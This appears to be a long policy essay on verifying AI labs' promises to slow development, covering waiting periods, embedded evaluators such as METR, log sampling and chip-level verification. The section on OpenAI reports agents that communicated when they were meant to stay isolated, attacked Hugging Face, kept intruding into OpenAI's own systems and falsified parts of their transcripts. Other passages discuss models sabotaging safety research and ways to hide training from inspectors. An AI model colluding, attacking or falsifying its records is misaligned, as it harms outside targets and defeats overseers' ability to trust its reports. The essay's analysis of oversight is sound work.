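The lab mostly gives up secrecy about its research here, and it cannot get that back once an assessor has read its plans. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. With a summary, the assessors have to trust whoever set up the AI system. Casper and colleagues add that a lab's own employees may leak more to competitors than auditors would, because AI companies regularly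 try to hire one another's researchers. This is a fair point about individual auditors, but a standards body that rival labs fund would need to convince each lab that nothing passed to the others.

### Continuing presence

Embedded evaluators would have the fullest access. They are outside assessors who work inside a lab with continuing access close to an employee's, and those at Anthropic have already started work. Amodei calls them the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wants them to examine training processes as well as finished models, and to report incidents.

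Evaluators' continuing presence matters because compliance can change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend combining periodic reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major events. A 14-day waiting period could start and end between two quarterly visits, so a lab could break it with no evaluator present. An evaluator on site then could notice a new model's name in a meeting and ask about it the same afternoon.

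Evaluators still have to trust that the lab hasn't hidden a project from them. They may also become less independent as they get to know the staff or consider applying for a job there. Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period for people moving between auditors and labs, in either direction. The drawback for the lab is that a few outsiders learn a great deal about its plans, methods and mistakes.

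### The least access each slowdown needs

This table assumes that the lab has no hidden models or chips, which is a separate problem.

| Form of slowdown | Least access that would verify it | Does anyone need to examine the weights? | What remains open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Public information | No | Whether early access for selected partners counts as release |
| Cap on training computation | Accounts of computing use, with the job logs behind them | No | Which jobs make models more capable |
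| Postponed training run | Notice of the run, and planning records from before the promise | No | When the run would otherwise have started |
| Waiting period | A register of internal models, and logs of their use | No | Which models the rule covers, and which uses count as research |
| Ceiling on measured capability | Queries to every internal model near the ceiling, including unfinished ones | Not usually | Whether the tests bring out everything the model can do |
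| Limit on the rate of progress | The same queries, and the date each model came into existence | Not usually | Whether scores from different dates are comparable |

For the first four, the assessors need to see what a lab is doing, and white-box access would add almost nothing. A ceiling on perplexity requires slightly more than query access, because an assessor has to see the probabilities the pretrained model gives to each token. Casper and colleagues call this "grey-box" access, and it reveals far less than handing over the weights would. White-box access is useful for a ceiling if the assessors suspect that a model is concealing what it can do.

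### Checking a 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which keeps a new frontier-advancing model out of capabilities research, is a useful test case because it seems simple. To verify compliance, an assessor needs the date training ended, a rule for which models it covers, and logs of what staff used the model for. A lab and an honest assessor could disagree about each of these.

Suppose a lab finishes pretraining a model on 1 March. It continues with reinforcement learning, lets most staff use the model for permitted work from 20 March, and makes its last change to the weights on 10 April.

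| The clock starts when | Start | End of the 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ends | 1 March | 15 March |
| Most staff can use the model | 20 March | 3 April |
| The lab last changes the weights | 10 April | 24 April |

If a waiting period starts at the end of pretraining, it ends five days before most staff have the model, so it delays almost nothing. *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) reports that METR dated Anthropic's internal models from when most staff got access. That date is sensible for a chart, but if a waiting period started then, a small research team could already have been using the model for weeks.

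The last change to the weights is a clearer event. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill that would start its waiting period then. During the wait, a developer could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. An assessor could confirm from the hash that the weights had not changed. But every correction restarts the clock, so a lab that found a minor safety fault on day 13 would have to choose between fixing it and using the model the next day.

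annawang avoids this by giving each checkpoint its own clock, which starts when the lab files the hash. The lab can continue training, and an auditor can release one named checkpoint early in an emergency. But a lab that filed a new checkpoint every day would, after the first two weeks, always have one that had just completed its wait. Its researchers would never have to stop and would simply work with a model that was 14 days old. This is still a slowdown, though a less dramatic one than "waiting period" suggests.

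Small disagreements about the start date can matter. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A lab that started counting five days early would remove more than a third of that wait.

How many models have to wait also matters. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that the 60- to 90-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He generously assumes that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to decide which models qualify.

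Suppose the threshold is five points on a capability index, and the last model to complete its wait scored 150. The lab then trains models that score 154, 158 and 162. If the assessor compares each model with its immediate predecessor, every step is four points and none of the models has to wait. annawang would instead compare each with the last model to complete its wait. The 154 model still does not have to wait, but the 158 model does, because it is eight points above 150. This prevents a lab from avoiding the rule by taking small steps.

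The lab and the assessor could still disagree about the score. A model might gain only three points overall while becoming much better at AI research, the ability the rule is meant to control. A lab also may not know how strong a checkpoint is before testing it. annawang would penalise a lab that declared a model exempt and later found it was not.

A standards body would have to revise the threshold often. After interviewing 50 experts about standards for bias in language models, Roberts and Ziosi conclude in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that traditional standards organisations are better suited to well-established problems and should leave detailed specifications at the leading edge to newer, more agile partners. SAFA could be one of those partners, since it is new and narrowly focused. But its founders would be setting a threshold that might delay their own next model.

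The last degree of access is to the lab's logs. If the lab kept records like those Larsen and Dean propose, an assessor could search them for every internal use of the restricted model during the 14 days, read the transcripts, and look up any research jobs the model launched. A request to make the training code run faster would clearly be a violation, while a test of whether the model helps people make weapons would clearly be allowed.

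Many uses would fall between safety research and capabilities research. Suppose a safety team has the new model write 10,000 examples of honest answers, and the lab uses them to train the next model. The next model may become both more honest and better at difficult questions. Larsen and Dean would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. Under that definition, the waiting period would prohibit a lot of useful safety work, but a looser definition would let a lab call almost anything safety work.

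Staff could also use the model outside the lab's internal systems, for example through an ordinary customer account if the lab had already released it. Lifland argues that auditors would therefore have to check that researchers weren't using work done by publicly available models, including those of rival labs. Some violations would leave no useful trace. A researcher running a permitted safety test might get an idea from the model's answer and later try it with an older model. Only an interview might reveal this.

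The assessor can do this check without a copy of the weights or white-box access to the model. The difficult parts are definitions, which the labs and the body could settle in advance, and logs, which the labs would have to keep and share.

### Is partial access worth having?

One might object that partial access is meaningless, since a lab that wants to cheat will do it where auditors aren't looking. If auditors can see 95% of a lab's chips, the lab can run the forbidden work on the other 5%.

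This is a serious problem for a body that needs certainty, but a body that only needs to deter cheating can do a lot with partial access. Suppose a lab's staff have 100,000 logged sessions with a restricted model in a month, of which 20 break the waiting period, and an assessor reads 1,000 at random. Each session has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

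1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

That is twice the 9% needed in a mild prisoner's dilemma, but only half the 37% needed when the payoff from cheating was higher. With 200 violations, the chance rises to 87%. If the assessor reads 3,000 sessions instead of 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of the original 20 violations rises to 46%. These figures assume that the violations appear in the logs and that the assessor recognises them, so the true chances would be lower. Using AI systems to screen every session and flag some for a person to check would raise the chances.

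A lab could respond by moving the forbidden work off the logged systems, but it would then need separate chips and staff who knew about them, and it would have to give the auditor a false account. Larsen and Dean expect formal disclosures to prompt a lot of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. They want labs to publish the figures where misreporting carries a penalty, ideally in their financial disclosures.

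Partial access can do harm if people overestimate what it shows. If a body certified that a lab was complying after seeing only the models the lab chose to submit, rivals might relax when they shouldn't. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should disclose what access they had, since nobody can interpret their findings otherwise. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise can still use a report stating that an assessor found no violations in 1,000 sessions and had no access to the lab's other computing.

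The objection that a lab could train on a secret cluster is much stronger for a large or long slowdown. A lab that could win a decisive advantage in a few months would have good reason to pay for such a cluster. Neither sampling the official logs nor full access to the weights of every declared model would find it. A body with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for logs before weights, even though people usually mean weights when they talk about inspecting a model.

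## First results from outside evaluators inside the labs

Premise 4 is that the standards body cannot get the access it lacks. In 2026, METR, a non-profit with no legal power over any lab, worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and saw much that neither company had published. So outsiders can sometimes get this kind of access. Whether SAFA could get it too depends on why the labs agreed, what they held back, and how much control they kept over what METR could publish.

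### Anthropic's terms

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, whose job would include verifying that the company was keeping its safety commitments, whether or not other labs did the same. He also called on governments to require other frontier labs to admit them, and in November he made this requirement one of his five principles for a US law.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the detailed terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, desks in Anthropic's offices, and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. METR's other staff are not involved in the team's work.

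Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and information about its models' architecture, or internal design. It argues that architecture rarely matters for assessing risk and that evaluators, who also work with other labs, might disclose it by accident. Staff can still share architectural details with explicit approval when they do matter. Withholding these details would do little to hinder checks on a slowdown, since none of the six forms depends on a model's architecture. Withholding customer data could hinder them more, because an evaluator who cannot see customer accounts might miss researchers using a released model through one.

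METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic therefore cannot easily hide that it has removed something.

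These are the best terms Anthropic offers. In the lowest of its three tiers, the company decides what an evaluator sees and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. 春夏冬 describes an earlier review that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carried out on similarly restrictive terms. Anthropic gave SecureBio an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of further material, and answered more than 70 questions over two months, but it could have blocked the review.

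Anthropic says it admits evaluators voluntarily, so it could presumably end the arrangement, subject to its contract with METR. OpenAI has promised to match the arrangement, but it is not clear that OpenAI or Google has yet given anyone comparable access. Companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which is a much looser commitment. No common standard exists for what evaluators should see, so each lab negotiates its own terms. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

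### How fast Anthropic was moving

The test most relevant to a slowdown began before these terms existed. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study needed the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

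METR also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Assessors with only a finished model could have obtained very little of this.

To measure the pace, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It then made a broader judgement about tasks with clear criteria for success.

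| Estimate | Rate of progress relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has exactly doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI.

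Before this, well-informed people had drawn quite different conclusions from the public evidence. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

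He may be making slightly too much of the numbers. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published in a system card, to about 1.9, and both figures are well within METR's confidence interval. The more important change was that an outside organisation had seen the internal models and confirmed roughly what Anthropic was telling people.

An interval that wide would make a limit on the rate of progress hard to enforce. If the labs had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times their earlier rate, METR's central estimate would put Anthropic well over the limit, but the bottom of the interval is exactly 1.5, and including other developers' models would bring the estimate below the limit. Anthropic could dispute the finding in good faith, even after 11 weeks of outside scrutiny. A promise to keep a new model out of research until a certain date would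 be easier to judge.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR concluded that it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This conclusion matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether a slowdown is urgent, but they have to take METR's word for it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another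 expert who saw the same evidence might therefore have disagreed with METR's conclusion.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. The October terms limit redactions to narrower categories, which might have spared some of the evidence from redaction. But those categories cover confidential intellectual property, and Anthropic decides what counts, so it might well have removed much of the same material.

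Anthropic said it was protecting information from other AI developers, but two of the largest are founding SAFA with it. Anthropic therefore has little reason to give SAFA what it would not let METR publish. SAFA could instead rely on evaluators who see the evidence and pass on only their conclusions. The reported plan already has SAFA setting qualifications for auditors.

An evaluator's conclusions might be enough to keep a slowdown going. Anthropic's rivals need to know only whether it observed its 14-day waiting period, and they can learn that without learning how it trained the model. They would have to trust the evaluator, however, and would do so more readily if it also worked inside their own labs and they had seen how careful it was.

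### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from the models it had on 15 July. It said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a factor above two plausible.

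Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was "less than two" may well have been literally true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration. METR calculated from the private figures a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A standards body that triggered a slowdown at some level of acceleration would face the same difficulty, because a lab just below the trigger could choose its wording carefully and only someone who saw the underlying figures would notice.

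In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

METR has changed its mind on other subjects as well after seeing private evidence. 春夏冬 describes an October review of what Anthropic had written about misaligned models. After reading the private version, METR thought that models were more likely to sabotage safety research in two ways than the public version suggested, and that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had redacted. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing from the company.

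### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

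The outside evaluators found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously thought only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI published its own account the same day, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis.

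OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. They could not look into similar behaviour during training, which had begun in May, or the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. They could not query the main model involved, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

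OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report notes.

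The investigation also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR saw this in about 7% of those it evaluated, always on a small scale, but could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. A lab that keeps its promises might therefore still hand over inaccurate logs, so an auditor would need records that the models could not alter.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it knew that its report might discourage labs from inviting investigators after future incidents. It admits that these concerns affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive findings. An evaluator checking a slowdown would be under even more pressure, because a finding of non-compliance could end the agreement and cost the evaluator its access to the lab.

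### Can invited evaluators be a real check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The piece was written in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms, but most of the criticism still applies. It starts with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

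METR's published work is the best evidence that outside evaluators can stay independent of the labs that host them. Within six months, METR called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, described another of its public statements as too weak, and said that its monitoring was worse than it looked. Evaluators who had grown too close to their hosts would be unlikely to write that. But readers cannot tell from published criticism what METR left out, and METR's remarks about the OpenAI report suggest that evaluators do face pressure.

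METR takes no payment from the labs for these assessments, so funding is less of a threat to its independence than to that of Accenture, a consulting firm that is also due to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says pooled or government funding would be better. SAFA could help if its members paid into a common fund and it assigned the evaluators. No evaluator would then depend on the lab it was assessing, though all of them would still depend on the industry.

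Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. The Anthropic assessment took about 28 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, to answer one broad question about one lab. At OpenAI, three people had so many long transcripts to analyze that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Putting six evaluators at each of SAFA's three founders would take only 18 people, but they would need to understand how labs train frontier models, and the labs want to hire the same people. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods, according to EconoTimes. A standards body could at least solve that problem by setting common methods.

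Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated OpenAI, raises a more basic difficulty in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until such methods exist, she wants the evidence to be public so that safety standards don't rest on opaque judgements. Anthropic's redactions in November meant that readers had to rely on a judgement of this kind.

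This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to certifying that a lab has slowed down. Experts may disagree for years about how to measure a model's willingness to deceive people, but an evaluator with access to the logs and the staff could usually determine whether researchers used the model before a certain date.

Gyges's remaining complaint is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That is a serious weakness in a regulator, which has to be able to stay when a lab wants it gone. It matters less for an agreement among labs, provided that the others find out when an evaluator has to leave. If Anthropic expelled METR during a slowdown, its rivals would suspect a violation and could stop complying. A lab would then lose nearly as much by expelling an evaluator that had found a violation as by letting it report the violation.

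A lab could avoid this by letting the contract lapse when the timing would not raise suspicion, or by never inviting evaluators. SAFA could deal with both by requiring each member lab to admit evaluators for a fixed term, and by announcing any early departure. Anthropic already accepts something close to this. The rule would not apply to labs outside SAFA, and it would do little about work that a member kept from its evaluators.

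## Finding work that a lab does not declare

An evaluator working inside a lab could examine every model, training run and chip the lab declared and still not know whether the declaration was complete. A declaration is the lab's own statement of its models, training runs and computing use. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a lab has four internal models but declares only three, and describes them accurately, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

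An inspector can more easily check that a lab's declaration is correct than that it is complete, because the inspector knows where to look for declared work but has to search for anything the lab left out.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The two terms come from nuclear safeguards, the measures the IAEA uses to verify what countries declare about their nuclear activities. Until 1991, its inspectors concentrated on declared facilities, including those they visited in Iraq. After the Gulf War, inspection teams discovered that Iraq had also run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) shows huge magnet poles they found, which Iraq needed to enrich uranium, and reports that Iraq refused one team access to sites in June 1991. In a statement recorded by the IAEA, the United Kingdom said that Iraq had pursued the programme extensively over a considerable period and had tried to conceal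 it.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program exposed the flaw in checking one facility at a time. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed that inspectors had to verify the absence of undeclared material as well as the proper use of declared material. A participant in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recalls that Iraq's declaration "was not the most reliable" and that third parties also gave the IAEA information. In May 1997, the IAEA board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places beyond its declared facilities.

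The wider access let the IAEA conclude more. In its statement for 2006, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the IAEA concluded only that *declared* nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 78 countries that had full safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. Where a country applies the protocol faithfully, the IAEA can reach a "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. It had done so for 72 countries by the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

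Even the broader conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of undeclared material or activities. In December 1998, after seven years of unusually intrusive inspections in Iraq, there was still some uncertainty about whether the country had declared everything, according to another document reproduced by the Acronym Institute. A standards body that required certainty that a lab had declared everything would never certify any lab.

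METR's evaluators can look around Anthropic more freely than inspectors could look around Iraq before 1991. But most of what the evaluators see comes from Anthropic's own systems and staff, so they would also need evidence from outside the company to check whether anything is missing.

### Chips the inspector does not know about

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, adapts the IAEA's approach for computing. A lab could do undeclared work on chips the inspector knows about or on chips hidden from the inspector. A lab that wants to cheat will choose whichever is less likely to get it caught. If an inspector has an 80% chance of finding undeclared work on known chips but only a 10% chance of finding hidden chips, the lab will use hidden chips and face a 10% chance of being caught.

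Large numbers of AI chips are hard to acquire secretly because so few companies make them. TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they use. An inspector could compare a lab's declared stock with the sellers' records. A publicly traded lab also has to account to its auditors for billions of dollars of equipment.

Outsiders have already traced many of the world's AI chips without their owners' help. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities holding 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

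Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Those smaller sites matter more as training becomes more efficient. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 next year and about 3,300 the year after. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a verification system to fail.

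A lab can also rent chips, in which case the cloud provider has its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use providers' allocation logs and bills to calculate how much computing each customer has used:

computing = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. Providers would report the totals twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. They would probably also have to share data with one another, since a customer could divide its work among several providers. These records are valuable because the provider has no obvious reason to lie for its customer. They are less useful for a company such as Google, which runs much of its AI work in its own data centres.

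### Undeclared work on known chips

After finding the chips, an inspector still has to work out what they are being used for. A data centre's electricity meter gives only a rough idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

More frequent power readings could help reveal undeclared training, because training repeats the same step many thousands of times and power use rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a meter taking 20 readings a second could detect this pattern at a facility that is supposed to be serving customers. In the model, training produces a regular signal, unlike serving customers.

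In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a related idea on a real chip. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a model using only recordings of permitted work, and it raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

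This is an impressive result, but it comes from one chip and a very small language model. The method also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If someone has corrupted the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving the inspector any sign of failure.

An inspector could also record the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging a timestamped hash of all the traffic into and out of a data centre. The lab would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This would test whether the lab had declared all the work in that data centre, but it would not help the inspector find a data centre that the lab had not declared.

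### Shavit's design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combines checks on the chips with checks on who owns them. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory, along with a hash of the copy that the lab cannot alter.
2. The lab keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
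3. Inspectors use sales and supply-chain records to establish which chips the lab owns.
4. They choose some of those chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes.
5. For each hash, the lab produces the transcript of the run that led to those weights, and inspectors test whether the transcript is genuine, partly by repeating sections of the training.

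One hash that the lab cannot explain is enough to reveal an undeclared run, so inspectors need to examine only a small sample. Suppose a forbidden run uses 4% of a lab's 100,000 chips for a year, and each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. A chip in the run then has about a 95% chance of holding at least one copy from the past 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. If inspectors examine 60 chips over the year, their chance of catching it is

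1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90

Smaller runs take far more work to catch. GPT-3's training run was about 1/400 the size of the one in this example, and Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine 24,300 chips a year at the same lab to catch a run that small.

Shavit says this design has unsolved problems. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. Labs also use AI chips for other kinds of computing, and until inspectors can reliably tell the difference, he would exempt some chips from the scheme. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the lab lets inspectors monitor. This leaves a smaller version of the original problem, because a lab could run undeclared work on the other chips.

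### What exists so far

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each work largely independently. One uses security features inside the chips, two use outside devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They expect that determined cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

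According to Koopmanschap and Barten, work at Oxford by Ben Harack and colleagues combines many of the same methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared it with seven other proposals and found that the eight, taken together, pay more attention to monitoring known facilities than to finding hidden ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the more effective ways of checking what chips are doing would take at least two years to develop.

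Engineers have started building some of this technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system on a rack of H200 chips and recommends using such systems alongside audits and whistleblowers. But David (in Somerville) (2026) acknowledges in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools are not ready to deploy.

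| Evidence | Stage in late 2026 | What an inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, permits and satellite images | In use by outside researchers | Smaller sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Cloud providers' logs and bills | Records exist, regular audits are a proposal | Work on chips that the lab owns |
| Sensors on chips | Experiments and pilots | Anything that resembles permitted work |
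| Hashes of network traffic | Design | Data centres the inspector does not know about |
| Shavit's saved weights | Design | Exempt chips and small runs |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Projects known only to a few loyal staff |

A slowdown is in one respect harder to verify than a complete stop. Checking that chips run only permitted finished models could support a full halt to training. A slowdown lets labs keep training, so it requires checking that training stays within agreed limits. Lui (2026) distinguishes these two checks in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* and considers the second more technically demanding.

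Most of these proposals, however, aim to catch governments determined to cheat. A government can order its chip suppliers, data centre operators and spies to help it hide something. A company has no such power, and would struggle to get its suppliers, cloud providers and auditors all to lie for it. A standards body for American labs could therefore learn a lot from ordinary business records, without waiting for new hardware.

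### Adding up the chip-hours

An inspector can use those records to test whether the lab's account of its computing adds up. Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100 chips, and an inspector has confirmed that number from sales records and site visits. Over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the lab has 100 million chip-hours available. The figures here are invented:

| | Millions of chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 100 |
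| Declared training and experiments | 50 |
| Declared customer service | 35 |
| Declared idle time and repairs | 7 |
| Unexplained remainder | 8 |

The cloud auditors' formula gives the size of the training run that could fit in the remainder. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might achieve 40% of that. Eight million chip-hours is 2.88 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so the largest possible run is

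10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.88 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 37 times the computing used to train GPT-3, and nearly three times the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025. The lab could do this much computing with 8,000 chips running for all six weeks. This is less than a sixth of the computing the lab declared for training and experiments, so it could not hide a second programme on the same scale. But it could hide a substantial model or a long stretch of reinforcement learning.

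The remainder could have an innocent explanation, since jobs crash, logging software fails, and staff put work in the wrong category. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. If those failed, the inspector would then ask for more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some chips or partial penalties.

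A dishonest lab could also produce a remainder of zero by exaggerating one of its declared figures. The inspector could compare the figure for serving customers with what customers paid, and check the figure for training by repeating randomly chosen parts of the declared runs. Baker and colleagues point out that exaggerated work would also look suspiciously slow for the number of chips it supposedly used.

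Larsen and Dean want each published account of a lab's computing to include the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. Even the 6% error they hope to achieve would be 6 million chip-hours in this example, enough for a run of 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the lab doubled its stock of chips over a year and training became three times as efficient, a 6% error would be enough to train a model that would have taken six times that many operations a year earlier.

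### Staff who report violations

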